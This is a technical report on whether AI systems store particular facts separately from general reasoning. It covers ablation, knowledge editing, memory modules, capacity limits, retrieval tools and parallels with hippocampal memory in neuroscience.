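# Facts in memory, reasoning in weights: whether AI systems divide their knowledge between two stores

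## The possible stores and the tests for separation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it one piece at a time. To predict well, it needs both particular information, such as who runs a company, and general abilities, such as applying a rule to a new case. Training normally stores both in the same billions of numbers. Engineers can also give a model a separate memory, but it is an open question whether the system will then put facts in the memory and keep reasoning in the network. The answer matters to people who inspect or correct AI systems, because a fact in a separate memory should be much easier to find and delete than one spread through a network.

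A model asked who the director of a certain company is could get the name from its weights, if the name appeared in its training data, from the prompt, if the user pasted in the company's annual report, or from a database record retrieved by the software around the model. All three sources can produce the same answer, word for word. If the director resigns, someone can correct the database in seconds and the user can paste in a newer report, but the old name stays in the weights until someone changes them.

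### Where a model can hold information

The numbers inside the network are its parameters, or weights. In training, the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a stretch of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for its slope and η for a small step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times. This is called in-weights learning, and it makes the weights a slow store, because a fact usually gets in through many small updates. Each update also changes parameters that other knowledge depends on, so learning one thing can damage another, which researchers call interference. After the main run, developers often continue training on narrower material, which is called fine-tuning.

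Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Attention lets tokens share information. For each token, the layer computes a "query" vector, compares it with a "key" vector for every earlier token, and mixes in the "value" vectors of the tokens that match best. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately, using matrices fixed in training. *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common hypothesis that attention reads the context while the feed-forward layers hold what the model learned in training, though it notes that this division has exceptions.

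The context is the text the model is processing plus the temporary state it computes from that text, including a cache of keys and values that saves recomputing them. A model can use a name or pick up a pattern from the context without changing any parameter, which is called in-context learning. The context is therefore a fast but usually short-lived store.

In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages in an external store and pastes them into the context, so the same document belongs first to the external store and then to the context. Zhang and colleagues call this the document's "dual identity". It causes confusion about why an answer went wrong, because the search may have missed the document, or the model may have had it and misread it.

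This report distinguishes four places where an AI system can store knowledge: the ordinary weights, a purpose-built memory module, the context, and external memory. Surveys often count only three. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), for instance, lists memory in the parameters, working memory in the context, and explicit external memory. That list groups purpose-built memory modules with the ordinary weights, but the division between those two matters most for this subject.

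| Store | Speed of writing | Manner of reading | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main weights | Slow: many small training updates | The input passes through the layers, with no separate lookup | Not directly; it takes special analysis |
| Memory module | Usually slow, by training; some designs also change it during use | By an address computed from the input, by similarity to trained keys, or by running a small network | Not directly, though in a lookup design one can log which entries the model used |
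| Context | At once, as text arrives | Attention over the tokens | The text, yes; the temporary internal state, no |
| External store | At once, by saving or changing an entry | A search program copies entries into the context | Yes, when it holds text or ordinary records |

The memory module is hard to classify because its contents are parameters. *Learning to Remember* (2026) notes that this sort of memory is often less transparent and harder to edit safely than memory outside the network. By contrast, the notes that some assistants save about their users belong to the external store, since anyone with access can open them.

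The table's first two columns are separate because a store that is read by lookup isn't always quick to write. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) describes lookup tables whose rows are slow to write because the model learns them in training, like any other weights. To read a table, the model applies a fixed formula, called a hash, to the last few tokens to get the row numbers. It then uses the retrieved rows to update its working vector: h′ = h + R(h, e), where h is the vector for the current token, e the retrieved rows, and R an operation that sets how they enter. A store can also be quick to write without being read by lookup. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Titans, an architecture that adjusts the parameters of a memory network while the model is in use and reads the memory by running that network.

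Zhoubian and colleagues treat the form of a memory and the timing of its updates as "largely orthogonal", which limits what we can infer about one from evidence about the other. The neuroscience theory of complementary learning systems concerns a fast learner working beside a slow one, so an experiment with a slowly trained lookup table doesn't test it, regardless of the experiment's results on facts and reasoning.

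### Facts, reasoning and the cases in between

I use "fact" to mean a particular piece of information, such as the director's name, that a system must have encountered because it could not have worked it out from other things. General reasoning means a procedure that works on new material. For example, given that every director signs the accounts and that Ortega is a director, the model concludes that Ortega signs them, and it could do the same with any other name. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge, the facts that a model can stably reproduce and others can verify, from ability, the processes it applies to a task.

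Researchers measure this by controlling what is in the model's context. A closed-book question allows no search and no supplied documents, so the model has to recall the answer. If the relevant Wikipedia page is in the context, the same question mostly tests reading. The cleanest tests of reasoning use invented material. In one test set used in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025), the model gets the rules of a made-up language and has to apply them, so no memory of the world can help.

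*Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which models that had learned a fact in the form "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A". A database row that pairs a company with its director can be used to look up either one from the other, but the trained model may have only something like a one-way association.

Multiplication tables fit neither definition well. A person can recall that 7 × 8 is 56 or work it out, and the answer looks the same either way. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* (Dowker, 2023) reviews patients who had trouble with one but not the other. One patient, DRC, had trouble retrieving number facts after a stroke, yet performed about as well as healthy people on numerical reasoning. Other patients kept the facts but lost the concepts. Merullo and colleagues found something comparable in a language model after removing weights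 it uses for recitation. Asked for the total of 20, 80 and 160 sheep, the altered model went through the same steps as the original and wrote down the correct sum, but answered 220 instead of 260. They leave open whether the model had memorised its sums or had lost some narrow mechanism for calculating.

Learned procedures are a problem for a different reason. Borrowing in subtraction is like a fact because it is specific and has to be taught, but it also applies to numbers the learner has never seen. Dowker mentions a university student with an A grade in mathematics who scored extremely high on every part of a numerical test except subtraction with borrowing, where she scored zero. It's hard to say whether she lacked a piece of knowledge or a piece of reasoning.

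The meaning of a word like "tariff" is arbitrary and has to be supplied, so in that sense it is a fact, but hardly any reasoning about trade can proceed without it. Researchers don't agree on how to classify word meanings. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, describe a study by Hanna and colleagues that grouped word meanings with grammar, and knowledge retrieval with reasoning. Names and set phrases are similar to word meanings, and Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, intended their trained lookup table, Engram, to hold them.

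So interpreting a change in a benchmark score requires looking at the questions. A drop on a mathematics benchmark does not show that a model has lost its ability to reason, and a gain on a knowledge benchmark may come partly from better reading.

### Ablation

Ablation means switching off or removing part of a model and seeing which abilities are lost. If removing a memory module ruins closed-book answers but does not affect performance on logic puzzles, the result is a single dissociation. This could happen just because recall is the more fragile ability, so that damage anywhere would harm it first. A double dissociation, in which removing part A harms recall but not logic and removing part B harms logic but not recall, is stronger evidence because fragility alone cannot produce both results.

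The idea comes from the study of brain injury. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* describes a patient whose lesion included the left angular gyrus and who struggled with multiplication but not subtraction. Another patient, with a left parietal lesion, showed the reverse.

Han and colleagues produced the same pattern in six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each of 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, they found the 0.1% of feed-forward neurons that mattered most and replaced their activity with values from a slightly altered problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Disrupting language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% in the reasoning domains, while disrupting physical reasoning neurons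 mainly lowered accuracy on physical reasoning. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce specialised parts. It doesn't settle whether facts are stored separately from reasoning, since recall of facts was not one of the four domains.

Merullo and colleagues come closer to it. They ranked components of the weights by how much the model's average error on a large sample of text depends on them, then deleted the low-ranking components from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

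| Type of task | Performance kept after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | 93–99% |
| Closed-book questions | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The effect varied widely between kinds of fact, which the averages don't show. Accuracy on who heads which company, the example at the start of this section, fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest city of a country barely changed. So recall and logic depend on different weights to some extent, but most closed-book ability remained after the cut. This is a single dissociation, and a double dissociation would also need a cut that harms logic and spares recall.

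A double dissociation may not show that two functions depend on separate, dedicated parts. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the method to a chip that engineers understand completely. In a simulation of an old games processor with 3,510 transistors, they removed transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Some removals stopped only *Donkey Kong*. Those transistors perform basic operations, such as adding binary digits, and are not specific to *Donkey Kong*, but that game happened to need them where the other two did not.

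In the same debate in psychology, Chater concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general rule for inferring separate modules, although even a single dissociation can rule out theories that cannot reproduce it. *Commentary on Thomas* points to neural network models that offer another explanation for such patterns, in which one integrated system produces them. I think passing the ablation test shows only that a system depends on different parts for the two abilities, under that kind of damage and on those tasks. The system may still keep second copies of its facts elsewhere, and the removed part may have other functions. Failing the test isn't conclusive either, because a spare copy can mask the loss.

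### Replacing the store

This test changes the contents of the store and leaves the main weights fixed. The tester replaces a director's name in the database, preferably with an invented one that cannot have been in the training data, and asks the question again. If the new name appears in the answer and the model reasons as well as before, the store controls that fact.

The model may nevertheless hold the old name in its weights and defer to the document. To find out, one has to remove the store. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the same questions with outside evidence and tools disabled, then with a frozen search index, and then with live search. If the model still recalls the fact reliably without outside evidence or tools, they attribute the answer to the parameters. A system can therefore pass the replacement test with all its facts duplicated in the main weights, and deleting a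 record from such a system would not remove the fact.

The test is harder to run on a memory module because its entries are vectors fitted to one network during training, so nobody can type in a new name. The model may also override what it retrieves. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes lookup layers, included in DeepSeek's released model V4.1-Flash, in which a learned gate suppresses an entry that conflicts with the context. If the answer stays the same after a swap, the fact may never have been in the table, or the gate may have suppressed the new entry.

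### Editing one fact

Knowledge editing is the attempt to change a single fact without changing anything else. This is trivial in an external store, but in the main weights it requires a calculated adjustment. For example, a method called ROME makes a rank-one change to a matrix in a middle feed-forward layer, W′ = W + uvᵀ, with the vectors u and v chosen so that the new association replaces the old one.

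Zhang and colleagues list three things to measure after an edit. Edit success is whether the new answer appears. Locality is whether neighbouring facts, such as the director of a rival firm, stay the same. Drawdown is the loss in general performance. I would also test the reversed question (which company does this person run?) and a question whose answer depends on the new fact, because an edit that works for only one wording is more a change to a response than to the system's knowledge.

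A clean edit shows that someone can change the fact at that spot without much effect on other knowledge, but not that the fact was stored there. The edit could override the original fact without removing it. One clean edit is also weak evidence that many edits would stay clean, since Zhang and colleagues report that edits made in sequence or in batches readily affect other knowledge.

### Adding facts without loss of skill

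The last test is for interference. If a model stores facts separately from reasoning, it should be able to learn many new facts and still reason as well as before.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried this with models of about 1.3 billion parameters. In one model, they replaced a feed-forward layer with a memory of a million trained slots, where each reading head reads only a few dozen slots per token. They then taught the models 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. For each fact, they updated only the 500 slots in the memory model that the fact used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The memory model's scores on a different set of factual questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they fine-tuned all the weights of a standard model and 71% when they used LoRA, which trains only a small add-on to the weights.

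The score that fell measures factual recall, so the result shows new facts pushing out old ones, which is not quite the same as facts damaging skill. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) provides some evidence of damage to skill. Full fine-tuning on factual questions severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while sparse memory updates caused little forgetting.

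Anyone running this test has to report how much the model learned as well as how much it forgot, because a model that learns nothing also forgets nothing and so passes. The context and the external store also pass almost by definition, because adding text to them changes no parameters. A pass is more informative for a memory module, but it still doesn't mean that the module holds only facts. When Lin and colleagues updated every slot that a new fact touched, instead of a selected few, the forgetting returned. They attribute this to some slots serving general purposes, such as helping to predict sentence structure.

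## Theoretical reasons for and against dividing knowledge

The interference that Lin and colleagues measured happens because facts share weights, but sharing weights also lets a network apply what it has learned about one thing to another. The main argument for two stores is based on this conflict. Other arguments for them are based on the timing of training and the weights' limited capacity, while the case against is mostly about what reasoning requires.

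### Interference in a very small memory

A simple example is a memory made of two adjustable numbers, w. Each item has a key, k, a vector of length 1 that works as its address. Reading an item means multiplying each entry of w by the matching entry of the key and adding the results, which gives the dot product w · k. The overlap between two keys is their dot product, so if item a has the key (1, 0) and item b has the key (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6. Unrelated keys have an overlap of 0, and identical keys have an overlap of 1.

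Storing the value 1 for a gives w = (1, 0). The memory now answers 1 for a. It also answers 0.6 for b, although it has had no training on b. If the correct value for b is 0, the error is 0.6, and one full correction subtracts the error times b's key:

w = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The answer for b becomes 0.6 × 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.48 = 0, as intended, but the answer for a drops from 1 to 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. The loss is the size of the correction (0.6) times the overlap (0.6).

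If b's key were (0, 1), the overlap would be 0 and training on b would not change the answer for a. But before that training, the memory would return 0 for b, whatever it had learned about a. Suppose a is a poisonous mushroom, b is a similar-looking mushroom, and the value represents danger. The 0.6 that the overlapping keys gave for b before training is then a sensible warning, which a memory without overlap can't give. Overlap helps the memory generalise from a to b, but it also allows training on b to change what the memory stored about a.

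Smaller steps don't help by themselves. If each correction removes a tenth of the error, the first one lowers the answer for a by only 0.036, but it also moves b only from 0.6 to 0.54. By the time repeated training has brought b close to 0, the answer for a is close to 0.64 again. Alternating between the items does help. Correcting a back to 1 and then b back to 0 leaves the answer for a at 0.87, and another round brings it to 0.95. With further rounds the weights approach (1, −0.75), which gives the right answer for both items. So the memory can hold both, and the loss came from learning one after the other.

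Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *Attention Is Not Retention*, write out the same effect for a memory that simply adds up many facts. With keys of length 1, reading fact j returns

v_j + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j)

where v_j is the correct value and the sum runs over all the other facts i. Every fact that overlaps with j adds some of its own value to the answer. In principle there is plenty of room to avoid this. By a standard estimate, N ≲ exp(ε²d/4), a space of d = 7,000 dimensions has room for about 40 million keys with no overlap above ε = 0.1. But training gives related things similar keys, because this is how a model generalises. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Lyon is a city in France" end up close together.

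Zahn and colleagues conclude that a memory for particular facts needs discrete addresses, such as a hash of the subject and the relation, and that no increase in size can replace them. A hash protects the capital of France from changes to the capital of Spain, but neither entry then provides any information about the other. Their conclusion applies only to facts that a system writes into a shared matrix while in use, and they accept that slow training puts a great many facts into ordinary weights. In the two-number memory, taking turns repaired the damage without changing either key.

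A less resource-intensive way to reduce overlap is to let only a few units respond to each item. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that sparser activity means less overlap between patterns, which neuroscientists call pattern separation. If each item switches on a random half of the units, two items have an average overlap of about 0.5, and the loss in the example above would be 0.25. If each item switches on 5% of the units, the overlap is about 0.05 and the loss 0.0025. The sparse memory slots that Lin and colleagues trained use this principle.

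### Complementary learning systems

O'Reilly and Norman were writing about the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain where far fewer cells fire at once than in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that mammals need the two structures because one learning system can't both record an experience immediately and learn gradually from many. On their account, the hippocampus records an experience and later reactivates it many times, mixed with others, and each time the connections in the neocortex change a little. In this theory, consolidation alternates between old and new items, which the fast store keeps available so that the slow store can learn them together.

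Much of the evidence comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampal system from a patient known as HM, he had profound difficulty remembering anything new. He had also lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation, but his intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the lost period reaches back 15 years or more.

In the animal studies that McClelland and colleagues review, damage to the hippocampus left older memories in better shape than recent ones. Rats that received the damage within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats that received it later did much better. This means that something about the memory had changed between the experience and the later damage. It also counts against a simpler explanation, that the brain makes two copies of every memory from the start, one short-lived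 and one lasting, because older memories should then never survive the damage better than recent ones.

Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need*, give two reasons why the system that learns structure must learn slowly. First, each experience is only one sample of the world, so learning in small steps gives a better estimate of what is generally true. Second, the best value for each connection depends on all the others, so early in learning the signals for how to change any one connection are weak and noisy.

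An animal with only a slow learning system would be in danger, because it needs to learn from a single encounter with a lion at a watering hole to avoid the place. Forcing the lesson into the slow network with one large change could damage what the animal knows about other, less threatening animals. The hippocampus can record the encounter immediately, but it has limited capacity, and its separated patterns don't capture what experiences have in common.

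The theory separates new particulars from accumulated knowledge, rather than facts from reasoning. Patients with hippocampal damage have trouble learning new facts, but they can learn to trace a figure in a mirror, and they judge as well as healthy people whether a new sequence follows an artificial grammar whose examples they have studied. They also retain old facts. Kumaran and colleagues assign semantic knowledge (facts about the world and the meanings of words) to the neocortex, together with perception, language and skilled action. So a fact passes through the fast store and, if it lasts, ends up in the same slow store as the skills. This accumulated knowledge includes most of what is needed to answer closed-book questions.

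Even that boundary is gradual. When people learn pairs of words, "dog–cat" is easier than "city–tiger" because they already associate dogs with cats. Patients with hippocampal damage remember fewer pairs than healthy people but get the same advantage from familiar ones. Kumaran and colleagues therefore place tasks on a continuum, with both systems contributing in different proportions. In response to contrary evidence, they also revised the theory to accept that the hippocampus supports some kinds of generalisation and that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge.

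*Retrieval-Based Model Accounts for Striking Profile of Episodic Memory and Generalization* (Banino, Koster and colleagues, 2016) directly tested whether generalising conflicts with remembering particulars. People studied pairs of objects, some of which shared an object, and then had to infer links between objects they had never seen together. They remembered individual pairs less well when the pairs overlapped, as such a conflict would predict. But the people who were better at inferring the links also remembered the pairs better. This suggests that a good memory for particulars can help with generalising, if people combine their memories when they answer.

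The theory transfers only partly to language models. An animal can't arrange its experiences in a helpful order, but developers shuffle text on every subject into one long training run, so the model already alternates between subjects. This removes much of the need for a fast store during the main run. The need returns afterwards, when the finished model has to learn a single new fact, such as a new director's name, without other text mixed in.

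### Which memories are worth consolidating

Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* that consolidation can do harm, though it looks purely beneficial in the original theory. Their model has three simple networks. A "teacher" stands for the environment and produces examples, each a mixture of a regular pattern and random noise. A "notebook" stands for the hippocampus and stores the examples immediately. A "student" stands for the neocortex and learns slowly as the notebook replays them.

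With a noiseless teacher, more replay always improved the student's predictions about new cases. When the signal was four times as strong as the noise, the predictions improved for a while and then got worse, because the student had started to learn the noise in the stored examples. When the noise was twenty times as strong as the signal, replay was harmful almost from the start. The problem was worst when the number of stored examples equalled the number of weights in the student.

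Sun and colleagues propose that the brain consolidates a memory only as far as this helps it generalise, and leaves the rest in the hippocampus permanently. In their example, a girl spends a day at a lake with her father. Birds will fly and fresh strawberries will taste sweet on other days too, so these facts should go into the slow store. Her father's shirt happened to match the strawberries. This coincidence predicts nothing, so it should stay in her memory of the day.

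The facts in a typical closed-book test are more like the sweetness of strawberries than like the shirt. Sun and colleagues discuss the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which is arbitrary, since no one could work it out, but also perfectly reliable. Their theory treats it as noise-free, so it belongs in the slow store. If they are right, an efficient learner would divide the facts themselves, keeping lasting ones in the weights and one-off ones in a separate memory.

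The theory is still speculative as an account of the brain. Sun and colleagues call its match with past experiments inconclusive, because nobody knows how to measure how predictable a real experience is. One result from their model also weakens the case for separate memories in AI. The notebook helped most when examples were limited and partly predictable, and the student could do without it when it had direct access to plenty of examples.

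### Information that arrives between weight updates

A system may need a fast store even if interference causes no trouble. Training adjusts the weights after the model has acted and the outcome is known. If a model has to use something it found out since the last weight update, that information must be in the network's internal state or in the text it is processing.

The usual example is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent has a limited number of pulls on several levers, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. The agent is a recurrent network, which carries a vector of activity from each step to the next. Researchers train it by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. They change the payout chances at the start of every episode and feed the network its own last action and reward. Then they freeze the weights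 and test the network on new levers. It tries several and settles on one that pays well. Because the weights haven't changed, whatever it learned about these levers must be in its activity.

Suppose lever A has paid out on three of four pulls and lever B on one of four. The agent needs roughly those four numbers to choose its next pull, but they are useless in the next episode. The weights are a bad place to store them because there is no reason why a training step should amount to adding one to a count. In its state, the network can update them with whatever rule it has learned. The weights hold the method of trying levers and comparing them, which remains useful from one episode to the next.

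The argument proves only that the information must be stored somewhere before the next action. That could be in the weights, since a training procedure can update them after every pull. The weights are ruled out when updates come too late or are too imprecise to preserve the record, which is true of language models as developers normally train and release them.

Some researchers took the bandit results as a sign that a learning algorithm had appeared inside the network. Critics replied that this is simply a policy (a rule for choosing actions) responding to observations, as when an agent that plays the video game *Pong* looks at the ball before moving the paddle. The bandit agent differs only in that its relevant observations are spread over time. Basic theory implies that the best policy for such a problem depends on the history of pulls and rewards, so successful training had to produce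 a policy that uses that history. Similarly, a language model that improves after a few worked sums may only be recognising that the text is about arithmetic, which it learned long before.

The critics are right that this kind of behaviour reveals very little about the algorithm producing it, because a large set of learned responses and a compact learning procedure could produce the same lever pulls. But their objection doesn't affect the point about storage, since both sides accept that the information about the levers is in the network's activity, not its frozen weights.

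The example supports dividing facts from reasoning only under certain conditions. The payout of a lever is a particular fact, the method of comparing levers is a general skill, and the two end up in different stores. But if lever A paid best in every episode, training would put that fact into the weights too. Where information is stored depends on how long it stays true, a criterion close to Sun and colleagues' predictability.

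### How many facts fit in the weights

Keeping facts in the weights takes up room. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by training small transformers on biographies of invented people. They drew the details at random, so they could calculate how many bits (yes-or-no choices) a model must store to reproduce them. A birth date is one of 67,200 possibilities and takes about 16 bits. The person's city of work adds no bits, because the employer determines it. Excluding the name, each biography takes about 47.6 bits.

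Models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters stored at most about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of their depth or width. Reaching that limit took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold about 14 billion bits, or about 294 million biographies at 47.6 bits each. With only 100 exposures to each fact, it could hold about half as many.

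Later estimates of the number have the same order of magnitude. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits and cites a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 by Morris and colleagues. At 3.6 bits, the count would rise to some 530 million biographies. Estimates of how much capacity real knowledge requires differ much more. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits exceed the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that learning every fact in the database Wikidata would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Neither estimate refutes the other, because they count different facts and assume different amounts of training, but they leave it unclear how soon a real model runs out of capacity.

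Models seldom reach the best case. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful text with seven times as much junk, the models stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Putting a special marker in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. Facts therefore compete for space with whatever else is in the training data. These experiments don't show whether facts also compete with reasoning, because the data contained nothing to reason about.

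A memory module also consists of parameters, so the same limit applies to it, but it can save computation. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network process each token. It used 8.8% of its parameters at a time, yet its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. Capacity thus depends much more on the total number of parameters than on the number in use. This helps explain the appeal of lookup tables such as Engram. Cheng and colleagues had to decide what share of a fixed number of parameters to set aside for that table.

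### Recall through a tool

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that must memorise a database with one that can query it, and proves that an external store avoids the limit.

For memorising, the proof is a matter of counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each can have at most 2^(bP) different settings. If it is to be able to learn any possible database, it needs at least one setting for each. With 1,000 people and one attribute that can take 100 values, there are 100^1000 possible databases, so bP must be at least 1,000 × log₂ 100, or about 6,644 bits. In general,

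P ≥ (|N| / b) × Σ log₂ |V_a|

where |N| is the number of names, |V_a| is the number of values that attribute a can take, and the sum runs over the attributes. The number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts. Houliston and colleagues note that in practice b should be about 2, on Allen-Zhu and Li's evidence, however many bits the computer uses for each parameter.

For querying, they show how to build a transformer with at most eight blocks that answers any number of such questions. It recognises the attribute in the question, writes the standard query for it, copies the name into the query, and copies the returned value into its answer. The transformer's size grows with the square of the number of attributes and doesn't depend on the number of people. The total amount of information hasn't shrunk, since the database now holds it.

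Such a network provably exists, but training might not find it, so Houliston and colleagues trained small models of up to 600,000 parameters with and without the tool. Models without the tool needed about 8.14 extra parameters for each extra fact. Facts in this data average 7.8 bits, so these models stored roughly 1 bit per parameter, half of what Allen-Zhu and Li found with long training. Models with the tool also needed more parameters as the number of facts grew, but only up to about 1,000 facts.

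A system doesn't put facts in a separate store merely because it has one. The models trained with fewer than 1,000 facts memorised the answers even though they had the database available during training. Given a new database, they did worse than a model that gives the same reply to every question. Training produced the general procedure for querying the database only when there were too many different facts to memorise easily.

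Houliston and colleagues then took already trained models, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, and taught them between 500 and 50,000 new facts. They checked for side effects with HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a text. Scores stayed almost the same for models that learned to query the database but fell for models that memorized the facts. The small models' scores fell most, and even the larger models declined beyond 10,000 facts. Models learned to use the database in fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts, although training sometimes became unstable if it went on too long.

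This is evidence that new facts interfere with older abilities, but HellaSwag measures a general feel for language and everyday situations more than reasoning. The fine-tuning also presented the new facts in a block, which was the order that caused the damage in the two-number memory, so mixing in older material might have prevented some of the loss. The experiment provides little evidence about facts that a model learns during its main training run.

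### The case for keeping facts in the weights

The transformer in Houliston and colleagues' proof stores no facts about people and doesn't need to, because every question already contains the name and the attribute to look up. Real problems seldom specify what to look up. If a patient develops a fever a week after a trip to West Africa, a medical database can help the doctor confirm a suspicion of malaria in seconds, but the doctor has to think of malaria before searching for it.

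A system can partly avoid this problem by searching with a description of the whole case, which may well bring up a page on malaria. This works better when the record resembles the situation than when connecting the two takes several steps of reasoning. Zahn and colleagues trained a router that decided with 97.8% accuracy whether to send a query to their fact store or to the network's weights. However, the router starts with a question somebody has already asked, which makes its task easier than recognizing what to ask.

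Ordinary understanding also depends on facts. A reader who learns that the Seine has flooded an embassy infers at once that this probably happened in Paris, because the Seine runs through Paris and embassies are usually in capitals. The reader doesn't need to look up either fact, but a system that kept both in an external store would have to, or it would miss the inference. Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that answering from the weights takes less computation and time, since the model doesn't have to write a query or wait for a reply. The saving is small for one question but adds up over a long argument, which may use hundreds of facts.

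Facts are also hard to separate from general knowledge. Houliston and colleagues made some of their data regular, so that people with the same family name tended to share a birthplace, an address and an occupation. Models needed fewer parameters for the same number of facts as the data became more regular. When a whole family comes from one town, a member's birthplace is partly a fact and partly the application of a rule. A good learner would keep the rule in its weights, and would therefore keep much of the fact there too.

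A model has to encounter particular facts to learn a rule from them, but it can keep the rule without keeping the facts. In Sun and colleagues' model, a student learns the regular part of its examples and stops before it has memorised the rest.

The same reply applies in part to the claim that skill is stored experience. Patients with amnesia get better at mirror tracing over several sessions, so practice leaves them with a skill even when they don't remember the sessions. Other skills, though, include particular facts, and removing those facts would damage the skill. Kumaran and colleagues describe early networks that learned to read English words aloud, using the same weights for the general rules of spelling and for common words that break them. "Pint" breaks the rule that "mint" follows, so reading it aloud takes a particular fact about that word, and a person who lacked the fact would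 read less well.

These objections apply mainly to moving every fact out of the weights. They are much weaker for facts like a telephone number, a company's new director or the date of a user's appointment, because very little reasoning depends on such facts until somebody asks about them.

### Predictions

The arguments lead to different predictions about the results of building and testing a system with two stores. In the table, "separation" is the view that particular facts will tend to end up in the memory and general reasoning in the main weights. "Mixture" is the view that useful reasoning needs many facts in the same weights.

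| Test | Separation | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with a memory available | Once there are many facts, they go into the memory and the weights keep the means of using them | The weights keep their own copies of facts that come up often |
| Remove the memory | Closed-book recall collapses and reasoning about supplied material survives | Rare facts disappear, common ones remain, and some reasoning suffers |
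| Keep facts out of the main weights from the start | A smaller network reasons as well as before | Reasoning gets worse in the subjects whose facts are missing |
| Train many new facts into the main weights | Reasoning declines, soonest in small models | Reasoning holds up if training mixes new material with old |
| Compare different kinds of fact | Arbitrary facts go to the memory, even if they are common and permanent | Common and lasting facts stay in the weights, and only rare or changing ones go to the memory |

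Both views allow for a large external store to improve recall of rare facts, so that improvement would not distinguish between them. The capital of France is a better test because the fact is arbitrary, permanent and extremely common. If a model whose external memory works well can still name the capital after that memory is removed, then where the model stores knowledge depends on how often and for how long a fact is useful. Experiments on in-context and in-weights learning can test this more directly by varying how often each item recurs in the training data.

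Keeping facts out of the main weights is the hardest test of separation. A network trained that way would have to reason well about malaria or embassies when given the relevant pages, and retrieve those pages when nobody has mentioned them.

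## Training experiments on which store a network uses

During training, too, a language model can often predict a company director's name either by copying it from earlier in the text or by recalling it from its weights. The training error doesn't show which route the model took, so several groups have investigated this by building small artificial tasks that can be solved either way.

### Labels that a network can copy or memorise

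In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each of about 1,600 characters kept the same numerical label throughout training. Twenty people had each drawn every character once. The network received eight images with their labels and then a ninth image, whose label it had to predict. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could either find a match and copy its label or recall the label from its weights. In the other sequences, the images were chosen at random, so the first eight rarely helped.

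Chan and colleagues then tested each strategy separately. They measured in-context learning with characters absent from training, randomly labeled 0 or 1, and put four examples of each in the context. The weights held no information about these labels, so the network could score above 50% only by using the context. They measured in-weights learning by showing the network a character from training with no example of it in the context. A random guess on this test would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

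The more bursty sequences the training data contained, the better the network did on the first test and the worse it did on the second. Training on more characters had the same effect. With 100 characters the network mostly memorised labels, and with 1,600 or 12,800 (including rotated and mirrored versions) it relied more on the context. This was partly because each character appeared less often, but the network trained on 1,600 characters also had to see each one more times to memorise its label. Using more varied drawings of each character also increased in-context learning, which surprised the researchers. The variety made the whole task harder, but it hampered memorising more than copying.

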